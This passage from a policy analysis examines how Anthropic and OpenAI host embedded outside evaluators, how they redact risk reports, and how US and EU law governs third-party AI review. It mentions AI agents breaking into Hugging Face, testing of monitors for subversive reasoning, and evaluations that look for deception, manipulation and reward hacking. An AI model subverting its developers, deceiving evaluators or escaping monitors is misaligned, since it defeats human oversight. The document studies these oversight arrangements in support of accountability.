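Opus 5.5 came out after the August Risk Report, so a full Risk Report may not cover it until the next one, which could come as late as February 2027. Anthropic's promises to disclose redactions and arrange external reviews apply to Risk Reports, and the policy doesn't clearly extend them to a system card or a separate analysis. The public may therefore have to rely on a document with weaker guarantees for the first few months after a release, when many customers are already using the model.

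### When is it reasonable to redact?

Anthropic's stated reasons for redacting a Risk Report include legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and privacy. The company must disclose each redaction and aims to justify it briefly, though it warns that the explanation will often be very general. OpenAI may redact or summarise its findings "where necessary", for example to protect safety or intellectual property, but it doesn't promise to say where it has done so, so readers may not know to ask about what is missing.

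The risk of misuse is the best reason to redact. Publishing a working attack on an unpatched browser or a detailed plan for spreading a pathogen would be reckless. OpenAI kept its biological attack scenarios private for this reason but showed them to selected outsiders for comment. The risk doesn't justify redacting most of what a reader needs, because an attacker learns almost nothing from an indicative threshold, the number of experts in a baseline, or the fact that two members of a safety group disagreed.

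Developers also have to keep some test questions secret so that models can't learn the answers in training. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench shows how misleading a public test can become. A company can still describe a secret test, give its size and report the results, as OpenAI did with an unpublished set of 60 questions on tacit knowledge. Outsiders can't repeat a secret test, so it would help if an independent evaluator held a copy.

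Redactions to protect trade secrets are harder to assess. A company shouldn't have to reveal how it trains its models, but in automated AI research the commercially sensitive facts may be the ones that determine the risk, as happened with METR's November review of Anthropic. An outside reviewer can say whether such redactions matter, but everyone else has to trust the reviewer.

Legal duties such as export controls or national security rules can leave a company no choice but to withhold information. But Anthropic's legal category also includes contracts with third parties, and a company has some control over what it signs. If it agrees to keep an evaluator's results secret, it shouldn't later treat that secrecy as imposed by law. It could instead negotiate the right to publish at least the result and the evaluator's main reservations. Laws can also require disclosure, as California's does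 with transparency reports.

A company can often remove the dangerous detail and keep the part that readers need. OpenAI could have published, without revealing any software flaws, the cybersecurity test score that would have indicated a Critical model. If even a summary would be dangerous, the company could say when it will reconsider the redaction, such as 90 days after the makers of the affected software release a fix. Many cybersecurity findings would become safe to publish that quickly, but most trade secrets and details about pathogens wouldn't.

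## What rights do embedded evaluators have?

An embedded evaluator works inside the company with access to its internal systems, and so can see much of what the company leaves out of a system card or redacts from a Risk Report. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to host such evaluators in autumn 2026. At Anthropic, METR sees nearly as much as the company's own risk staff and can publish its conclusions without the company's consent. OpenAI's evaluators have narrower assignments and less freedom, though at least two of them can tell the public when OpenAI's restrictions have limited their conclusions.

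### The pledges of September

On 12 September Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow the pace of frontier AI. The first step in his plan was embedded evaluators, and he committed Anthropic to taking it alone. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the commitment as "stronger independent, third-party assessment" of its models and safety practices. Sam Altman responded the same day with a similar pledge for OpenAI. According to Boise State Public Radio, he promised evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems.

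That phrase is ambiguous because employees have very different levels of access. A safety researcher may be able to read the training code, search old messages and ask a colleague why a test failed, while a salesperson may be able to do none of this. METR offered a more useful standard in October, which Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes. Under it, evaluators would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, including training code and the company's simulation tools.

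OpenAI set out its priorities and principles for outside assessors on 22 September. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company wanted assessors to examine its safety cases for training, evaluation, and internal and external deployment, checking whether the evidence holds up and whether staff followed the conditions in each safety case. OpenAI also wanted them to test its safeguards with "grey box" access, which generally means partial knowledge of how a system works inside.

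The question about following conditions matters because it amounts to a limited compliance review, which OpenAI's frameworks don't promise. But the principles also protect developers, who would get time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them and could request redactions. Time for repairs makes sense if the finding is a flaw that an attacker could exploit, but it is harder to justify if the finding is that staff ignored a safety rule, since publishing that wouldn't help an attacker.

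### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its arrangements on 15 October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* (2026) describes three tiers of access that the company is developing.

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Redactions | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | Anthropic can withhold approval altogether | SecureBio |
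| Middle | More information | No approval needed | Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can object publicly | None named |
| Top | Roughly that of an employee | Similar to the middle tier | Similar to the middle tier | METR |

Six METR employees have office space at Anthropic, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. This could be as valuable as the computer access, because evaluators often learn which files to open by talking to knowledgeable staff.

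Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic worries that details of its architecture could leak, since evaluators may also work for its competitors. It says it will generally try to share these details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. METR has also agreed to keep the team separate from the rest of its organisation, so that METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work.

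METR can publish its assessments of risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices, and Anthropic has no veto. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories that it has set in advance. If METR thinks Anthropic has redacted too much, it can say so publicly without revealing the redacted text.

These are much better terms than METR had for its October review of the misalignment chapter in Anthropic's Risk Report, which Anthropic could have vetoed. It is less clear how narrow the redactions will be in practice. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's study of automated research at Anthropic, which was published three weeks after the announcement. METR had been working on that study for months, so an older agreement probably applied. METR's first assessment entirely under the new terms will be a better test.

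SecureBio, in the bottom tier, has far weaker rights. Anthropic says it will consider expanding them after SecureBio finishes its review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Starting a new partner on a small project is sensible, but an evaluator who hopes to move up a tier has a reason not to annoy Anthropic. Anthropic could reduce that pressure by publishing the criteria for moving up, such as a clean security record, and committing not to consider the content of an evaluator's findings.

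Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, on model evaluations, adversarial testing, and assessments of whether models behave as intended. Anthropic says its partnerships other than the one with METR are at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. In October, it was in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face, the platform that OpenAI's agents had broken into in July. Hugging Face could contribute its experience as the victim of a failed safeguard, which few evaluators have.

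### Six days on site, and three weeks under escort

OpenAI had already let outsiders work inside the company twice in the summer. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring AI agents. The researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. CNA reports that OpenAI staff accompanied them on site and that the company devices they used never left the premises.

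OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact that summary, and the evaluators were not free to disclose any redactions. The public therefore couldn't tell whether the summary was short because the evaluators had kept it simple or because OpenAI had removed something. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

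The pilot had an effect. OpenAI told the evaluators, METR and Redwood, that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they said they hadn't verified this. A later agreement could give evaluators the right to return and check the fixes.

Two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit also investigated the Hugging Face incident. They first spent two days at OpenAI, which later invited them back twice, for a total of six days. There was so much material that the researchers "had to heavily delegate" their analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. According to Mother Jones, one of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' outputs were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

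The investigators were frank about these limits, which makes their report more trustworthy, but six days was too short. An investigator can't always tell on the first visit which records will matter, so a right to return would have helped more than an invitation that OpenAI was free not to extend. The three researchers had at most 18 working days on site between them. OpenAI's later agreement with Apollo Research provides for six people over four months, or about 500 working days if they all work full time.

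### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a non-profit laboratory that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the agreements as pilots. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors will get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. These resources include source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training).

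Apollo will assess four claims, which thezvi reproduces:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

OpenAI chose claims specific enough for Apollo to confirm or refute. A single genuine attempt in the records would refute the third, for example. But records that Apollo doesn't see could contradict a claim, so the value of its verdict depends on how OpenAI selects the evidence. For the first stage, OpenAI will provide selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, and records of behaviour that its monitors flagged. Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on the remaining three claims, and both will list questions that Apollo couldn't assess.

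METR is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well.) METR can set its own priorities within that run and will look partly for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. But OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the scope is "less expansive" than METR proposed in October. METR had wanted a broad survey of misalignment, including analysis of internal incidents such as the one involving Hugging Face. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in principle on a second, broader assessment of the monitoring system, but they have not agreed on the scope of that assessment.

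Transluce will examine whether OpenAI's own alignment evaluations are good enough to catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well. The six-week pilot starts in early December and will run over the winter holidays, when some of the people Transluce needs may be away. The two organisations intend to follow it with an assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include information on how evaluation results affect release decisions. Outsiders currently learn very little about this.

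Goodfire will analyse models during training to help OpenAI monitor and debug them. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish some findings. As thezvi says, this looks much like contract work. Better interpretability could make OpenAI's models safer, but an organisation that helps to fix a training run isn't well placed to judge it from outside.

### What can assessors learn from staff?

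A company can control what evaluators learn by limiting whom they can speak to, even if it gives them thousands of documents. OpenAI decides in advance which employees Apollo's team may speak to. According to Boise State Public Radio, if anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee could hardly use this route to report a problem discreetly. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people it hasn't approved in advance, but the company decides whether to agree.

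OpenAI also bars Apollo from publishing information from conversations with employees unless Apollo can establish it independently or OpenAI vouches for it in a formal attestation.

Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week in October. Apollo could look for the gap in the monitor's logs and, if it found one, publish the finding, subject to redactions. If Apollo had no access to the logs, it would have to ask OpenAI to attest to the engineer's account. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how the refusal limited the conclusions, but it could not repeat what the engineer said.

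There is a reasonable case for attestation, because an official answer is more reliable than a casual remark from an engineer, who may misremember or know about only part of a system. It also gives OpenAI a stake in accuracy, because a false attestation could harm the company badly. But the rule works best for facts that OpenAI is willing to confirm. For other facts, Apollo needs documents, which OpenAI can withhold because of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection", as Mother Jones reports.

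METR proposed in October that developers allow private staff interviews. OpenAI could allow them and still require evidence before publication. The assessor would hear an engineer's account without a manager knowing who gave it, and could then request the relevant logs.

### Redactions and disputes

Transluce, one of the assessors, gives the clearest account of OpenAI's terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, which covers access, pay, staffing, disputes and publication. This improves on the contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025, one of which made the agreement's own terms confidential.

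Transluce's team will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and their raw chains of thought. The team will also see selected alignment evaluations, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and safety case documents. Transluce can request more material but has no right to it, because OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will report publicly what it requested, what OpenAI declined, and how that affected its conclusions.

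The right to report refusals may be the most useful one that OpenAI's assessors have, because a company has some reason to grant a request if it knows the public will hear about a refusal. METR and Redwood had no such right in the summer. Transluce can now say whether OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and Apollo can explain how redactions limit readers' ability to assess the evidence.

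OpenAI can request redactions from Apollo's and Transluce's reports. It can't ask Apollo to redact a finding just because it is unfavourable. For Transluce, the permitted grounds are intellectual property and "other non-public information", and the latter could cover almost everything an embedded evaluator sees, since the point of embedding is to see what isn't public. Anthropic's narrow redaction categories protect its evaluator better.

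The agreement also bars Transluce from publishing any results about internal-only models. This is a serious gap, because some of a company's most capable models may be unreleased, and the public can't test those. If Transluce found that an unreleased model was deceiving its developers, it could tell OpenAI but would have to leave the finding out of its public report.

The one safeguard is the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to this committee, or raise concerns with the committee directly. Transluce says the committee is independent of management, so it may be willing to overrule a manager who is hiding an embarrassing result. But the committee is part of OpenAI's own governance, and the published terms don't require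 it to make its decisions public.

### The nine matters

The table uses the nine matters from earlier to show where the agreements are strong and which matters they don't address. It covers the three agreements with the most public detail. "None reported" means that no such term appears in the companies' announcements or press coverage, though the contract may still contain one.

| Matter | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
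|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | The agreement | The agreement | The agreement |
| **Selection** | Anthropic chooses the evaluator | OpenAI chooses the evaluator | OpenAI chooses the evaluator and approves each embedded staff member |
| **Independence** | No equity, no financial or operational dependence; team separate from the rest of METR | Conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods | The same, and no payment from OpenAI |
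| **Access** | Close to that of Anthropic's risk staff, with set exclusions | Selected models, data and records; approved staff | Selected models, evaluations and documents; more on request |
| **Timing** | No link to a release reported | Four months; no link to a release reported | Six weeks; no link to a release reported |
| **Publication** | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can challenge publicly | Two reports; redactions on request; attestation for staff accounts | Redactions on request; nothing on internal-only models |
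| **Reply** | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| **Effect** | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| **Enforcement** | METR can object publicly | OpenAI's dispute procedure; Apollo can disclose limits | Appeal to a board committee; Transluce can disclose limits |

Embedded evaluators have made their largest gains in access and publication, where outside testers and reviewers have long had weak rights. They have gained the least say over how a company responds to their findings. If METR concluded that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate, the public would probably find out, but no known term would require Anthropic to answer METR or delay a release.

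A duty to reply would be a small burden on either company, because it wouldn't give evaluators control over a product and the company could still explain why it disagreed. Linking an evaluation to a release is harder because these evaluators study ongoing practices as well as single models. But a company could at least commit to asking its embedded evaluators, before each major release, whether they have an unresolved concern, and to publishing the evaluators' answer.

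### Would the rights survive a change of heart?

The September pledges are more recent than either company's framework, so evaluators' rights to work inside the companies come from contracts, and the public knows about them from posts and press reports. Anthropic's policy includes related commitments, such as freedom to publish for certain reviewers of Risk Reports, but no commitment to let METR work inside the company.

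A contract protects an evaluator well, but only while it lasts. Transluce's pilot should be over by mid-January 2027, and Apollo's lasts four months. If OpenAI then declined to renew either agreement, the evaluator would have no right to stay, and OpenAI would not be breaking any promise in its frameworks. It might disappoint people who remember Altman's pledge, and it would have to find another way to meet the White House Accord, under which it agreed to independent assessments.

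Frameworks are also easy to amend, but readers can compare the new version with the old one, whereas a contract can expire without the public knowing unless one of the parties mentions it. A company that wanted its pledge to last could commit in its framework to hosting at least one embedded evaluator at all times, specify the minimum access and publication rights, and promise to announce any lapse in the arrangement within a week. The details could stay in the contract, where the company and the evaluator can adjust them as they learn what works.

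### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

OpenAI hasn't yet given anyone the employee-like access that Altman promised. The best evidence comes from Transluce, which says its own access is "not comparable" to an employee's and has little reason to understate what it negotiated.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. She also objected that none of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack. Slack messages are useful to evaluators because staff often write things there that they wouldn't put in a formal report, such as a worry that a test is too easy. But Slack also contains private conversations and trade secrets unrelated to safety. OpenAI could let evaluators search the channels used by its safety and training teams without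 giving them access to everything.

thezvi welcomes the agreements as credible work that nobody forced OpenAI to do, but calls the access "nothing like employee level". He also points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That omission is striking because OpenAI's September principles asked whether staff had followed the conditions of a safety case. Apollo or METR may come across a breach while looking for something else, but a compliance reviewer would look for one systematically.

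OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Both replies have merit. An assessor who can inspect checkpoints from OpenAI's largest training run has more access than almost any outsider had a year ago. But the lack of standards doesn't explain the gap between the pledge and the agreements, because Altman set one himself when he compared evaluators with employees.

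The most pointed criticism comes from three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, who argue that the new structure makes it easy for the company to keep things hidden. According to thezvi, all three were closely involved with METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI apparently dismissed them on the ground that they had shared information inappropriately in an outside safety collaboration. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?"

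Former employees may have a grievance, and outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were justified. But unlike most other critics, the three have seen how OpenAI handles outside investigators. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they could also affect the assessments, because an employee on Apollo's approved list may answer more cautiously if colleagues lost their jobs over what they shared with outsiders. OpenAI could counter this with a written assurance that nobody will suffer for answering an approved assessor's questions honestly.

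### Can a company choose its own watchdog?

Anthropic and OpenAI both pick their evaluators and negotiate the terms. Before Anthropic's announcement, researchers and evaluators were concerned that leading labs could have too much influence over reviews by restricting publication and controlling access, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Reuters had reported that both companies sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open, so pressure or negotiation seems to have changed the position of at least that company.

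The companies' fear is reasonable. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and a researcher who moved from one team to the other would carry valuable knowledge about a direct competitor. METR sensibly addresses that risk by keeping its Anthropic team separate, as does OpenAI by using cooling-off periods. These measures allow the company to share more, so a good evaluator should want them too.

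Commercial ties can influence what an evaluator wants to find. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. That rule would exclude a small firm that relied on Anthropic's fees, but Accenture is large enough to do a great deal of business with Anthropic without depending on it. Accenture also helps clients adopt AI, so it gains when they trust the models. Anthropic has given Accenture less access and weaker publication rights than it gave METR, which limits the harm a biased evaluation could do. Anthropic could go further by disclosing how much the two companies pay each other.

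thezvi cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but its position is also awkward, because it is unusual for an evaluator to give a neutral assessment of a company that might make another offer to buy it. Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI, which covers only its computing costs, devices and workspace.

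In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He argues that employee-level access brings employee-level volumes of material, and that the team will spend most of its time keeping up. The Hugging Face investigation supports his argument, since three people had to hand much of their reading to unreliable AI agents. Krell still prefers the arrangement to nothing. John Strand, who owns another security company, is much more enthusiastic and hopes it will become standard.

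Krell also uses Anthropic's own comparison of embedded evaluators to bank examiners against the company. Regulators place examiners inside large banks because a bank knows its own risks better than any outsider. Large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure, while METR has six people and a new agreement. Anthropic concedes that the comparison is imperfect. Banks also can't choose their examiners or decline to renew their contract, because a regulator sends them.

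A small team can be effective if it can choose what to examine. Anthropic's staff can't know in advance which training run or incident METR will examine, so they have a reason to handle all of them properly. OpenAI's assessors have less of this advantage because the company knows roughly what they will study from their agreements. More evaluators would help at both companies, but at OpenAI a wider scope would probably help more.

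METR's Ajeya Cotra, again writing for herself, warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. She argues that the science of loss-of-control risk is young, companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could cleanly confirm, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. She concludes that people can't develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgement.

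Her argument challenges Anthropic's main reason for embedding evaluators. Anthropic says it can't publish all the relevant information, so it shows that information to METR, which shares evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public. This works well if METR can publish enough evidence for other researchers to dispute its conclusions. If the redactions leave only the verdict, the public gets a more independent opinion than Anthropic's, but nobody outside METR can improve on its methods. Having embedded evaluators is therefore a poor reason for a company to publish less.

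### Google, Meta and xAI

Google and Meta have already given METR some of the access that an embedded evaluator would need. Both took part, along with Anthropic and OpenAI, in the pilot study of February and March 2026. According to METR, each company gave it access to the company's most capable internal models and their raw chains of thought, as well as non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and a public report, and the companies approved which non-public information the public report could include.

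METR designed the study to examine whole companies rather than single models, and to run periodically instead of waiting for a release. It could therefore cover internal models, which Transluce can't discuss publicly. But sharing models and answering questions gives evaluators less access than embedding them in the company, where they can find records that nobody thought to send them.

xAI wasn't among the four participants. Along with Google and Meta, it has signed the White House Accord, so all three have pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. They could satisfy that pledge with something closer to the summer pilot at OpenAI than to METR's place at Anthropic, and the terms on publication would be the first thing to compare.

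## What does the law add to a company's promise of outside review?

A company can't repeal a statute the way it can rewrite its framework or let an evaluator's contract expire. Lawmakers can require a company to describe how it uses outside reviewers, require it to undergo a review, or make it liable for breaking its own framework or misleading people about it.

The law's effect on a developer that uses no outside reviewers depends on what the law requires. If it requires only a description, the developer can comply by publishing a sentence that says it uses none. If it requires a review, the developer is in breach. If it only holds developers to their own promises, the developer is liable only if it promised a review. California and New York require a description and also hold developers liable for their promises. The European Union's code of practice calls for outside evaluation, with exceptions,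 and Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028.

### What California and New York make companies describe

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must write, publish and comply with a framework that describes their approach to ten matters, including the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of safeguards.

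The Act doesn't say how much the third parties have to do. OpenAI presents its Frontier Governance Framework as the framework that SB 53 requires. The framework says OpenAI "may solicit" outside input, which probably satisfies the Act because it describes an approach. This is close to the "if at all" in the Seoul commitments. The main difference is that California can penalise a company for publishing a framework that leaves out a required matter, so a company can't ignore the subject.

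SB 53's rule on transparency reports is more useful to outsiders. When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. A company may truthfully report that none were, but it has to report again for every such release, so readers could ask why it used three evaluators for one model and none for the next. The Act doesn't require the evaluators' names, the version they tested or the number of days they had, so a company can still make a brief look at a model sound like a serious test.

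Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, though the public doesn't receive them. Companies may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it as far as those concerns allow. OpenAI doesn't promise in its frameworks to disclose where it has redacted something, so the law adds a duty. Companies must also keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could later check whether the reason was honest.

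New York's RAISE Act, amended in March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It closely follows California's SB 53 on which developers it covers and what their frameworks must describe, including the use of third parties. Companies must report a serious safety incident within 72 hours, compared with the 15 days California normally allows. The act also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. Full-time officials may ask better questions about a vague framework than the public can. But like SB 53, the act doesn't require developers to hire an outside evaluator.

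### The audits that lawmakers removed

Both states considered mandatory audits. California's SB 1047 (2024) would have required developers of the largest models to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with the bill. It would also have created a state agency, the Board of Frontier Models (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. He agreed that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected to a solution not informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

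An earlier draft of SB 53 brought the idea back by requiring annual independent audits from 2030. Legislators removed the requirement in September 2025, shortly before the final votes. The RAISE Act also began with an annual independent audit requirement, but the version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 did not include it. The later amendments removed an even stronger provision, a ban on releasing a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

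Technology companies had argued that compulsory audits were too burdensome. Another, reasonable objection was that very few organisations could have done the work in 2025. But a shortage of auditors is a reason to delay compulsory audits rather than abandon them, and the California draft already allowed more than four years. A fixed date might have helped to end the shortage, because accounting firms would have known there would be demand.

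Without the audits, both states still require companies to describe what they do, but nobody has a routine duty to check whether the description is true. The attorney general has to suspect a problem before investigating. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". These hires should help, but a few specialists in a state office can't replace yearly audits of every large developer.

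Illinois has kept the audit. SB 315 requires one every year, regardless of what the company concludes about its own models, and a company can't cancel it by amending its framework, as Anthropic could cancel its yearly compliance review. The requirement starts in 2028, which gives auditors time to prepare but means that no such audit will be due while the companies train and release their next few generations of models. An auditor who checks a company against its own framework can also do little with a clause like "may solicit", because the company satisfies it whatever it does.

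Two other California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, deal with outside reviewers. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify developers' safety practices, and certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits over harm. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report auditors' misconduct. Neither version would have required developers to hire an outside reviewer. Later drafts may differ.

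One bill's register of auditors would have made it harder for a careless firm to move from client to client unnoticed. The other bill offered legal protection in return for certification, which would have given developers a reason to seek review, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. The state would have had to watch the certifiers closely, much as Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" to do.

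### What the European code requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. It leaves the choice between internal and external testing fairly open. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives more detail. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it complies with the Act.

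Under the code's Safety and Security chapter, signatories will ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. The code defines the qualifications partly by expertise and partly by the ability to keep information secure. It also calls for evaluators to have adequate access, information and time. The code is much firmer on testing models than OpenAI's and Anthropic's own frameworks.

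A company doesn't need outside evaluators if it can't find qualified ones despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 working days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also excuses the company when outside testing isn't available, but doesn't require it to look for a tester or show anyone that it did.

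The other exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already gone through the full process. Roughly, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, face no materially different risk scenarios, and have no other known feature expected to raise the risk. This is sensible for minor updates, because testing every small revision would take evaluators away from more important work.

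But the company runs the benchmarks. If it had only OpenAI's flat biological results for GPT-6.2 Astra, it might honestly conclude that the model was similarly safe and skip the outside evaluation that could have shown otherwise. OpenAI published outside results, so nothing suggests that it relied on the exception here. But the exception is least reliable when a model underperforms on familiar tests, which is also when an evaluator with unfamiliar ones is most useful.

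The company reports to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Its Model Report must include any available reports from external evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, while leaving the evaluators in control of publishing their own findings. The company must also explain its choice of evaluators or, if it used none, which exception applied. OpenAI's contract excerpts from 2025 required the company's written approval for publication, which is hard to reconcile with the code's provision that evaluators control the publication of their findings.

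The public gets less information than the AI Office. Signatories publish a summary of their framework and Model Reports only if, and to the extent that, this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. The AI Office may therefore know why a company skipped outside testing even if the company's customers don't.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI were among those that had signed the code by August 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the rule on external evaluators, and Meta declined to sign the code. Meta still has to comply with the AI Act, but it hasn't accepted that rule.

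Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act against these providers. It can demand documents. If those are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. For the evaluation, it can request access to the model through an interface or to the source code. It can also require a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

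These powers give the Commission a right of access to models, which none of the frameworks gives a government. A company can decline when CAISI or UK AISI asks for a model, but it risks a fine if it refuses the Commission's request. However, the Commission doesn't approve models before release, so a provider can put a model on the market, send in its report and hear objections afterwards.

### When a broken promise is unlawful

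Under SB 53, a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Since 2026, if such a company writes in its framework that it "will give an external evaluator four weeks with the model" and then releases the model without doing so, it breaks the law as well as embarrassing itself.

The evaluator can't sue over this, though, because only the attorney general can bring a case for these penalties. The company owes its duty to the state, and the evaluator only stands to benefit from it. The company can also remove the promise from its framework before releasing a model. SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish a material change and the justification, so on a literal reading it could delete the promise, release the model the next day and tell the public weeks later.

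A separate rule bars a large developer from making materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with its framework, or about catastrophic risk from its models and how it manages that risk. Statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. The rule also covers statements made outside the framework, including in blog posts, system cards and interviews. A company that announced an independent review that never took place could be liable even if its framework didn't mention reviews.

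The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for the companies concerned. It is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and the leading developers earn far more than the threshold. Fines for several violations would add up, but the publicity and the investigation would probably worry a company more.

The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's alleged lapse over GPT-5.3-Codex breached SB 53. The framework's wording was ambiguous, so a court would have had to decide what OpenAI had promised before deciding whether the company had kept that promise.

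The White House Accord of September 2026, at the opposite extreme from SB 53, provides no penalty if a signatory doesn't work with independent auditors or evaluators as pledged. But if a signatory falsely told the public that it had kept the pledge, a state could pursue the false statement under its ordinary law on deception. The accord might then matter mainly because it leads signatories to make statements about their compliance that could turn out to be true or false.

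| Law or pledge | What can lead to a penalty | Who can act | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Breaking one's own framework; missing or misleading publications | Attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act, from 2027 | Failing to make required disclosures; false statements | Attorney general | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
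| EU, AI Act | Breaching the Act; refusing documents or access | European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million; measures against the model |
| California, Unfair Competition Law | Unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices | Attorney general, and some private parties | Court orders; $2,500 per violation in state cases |
| White House Accord | Nothing in the accord itself | Nobody | None |

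### California's case against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, which covers conduct that affects a community or a considerable number of people. The title page doesn't cite SB 53, and the introduction doesn't mention SB 53 or either of OpenAI's frameworks.

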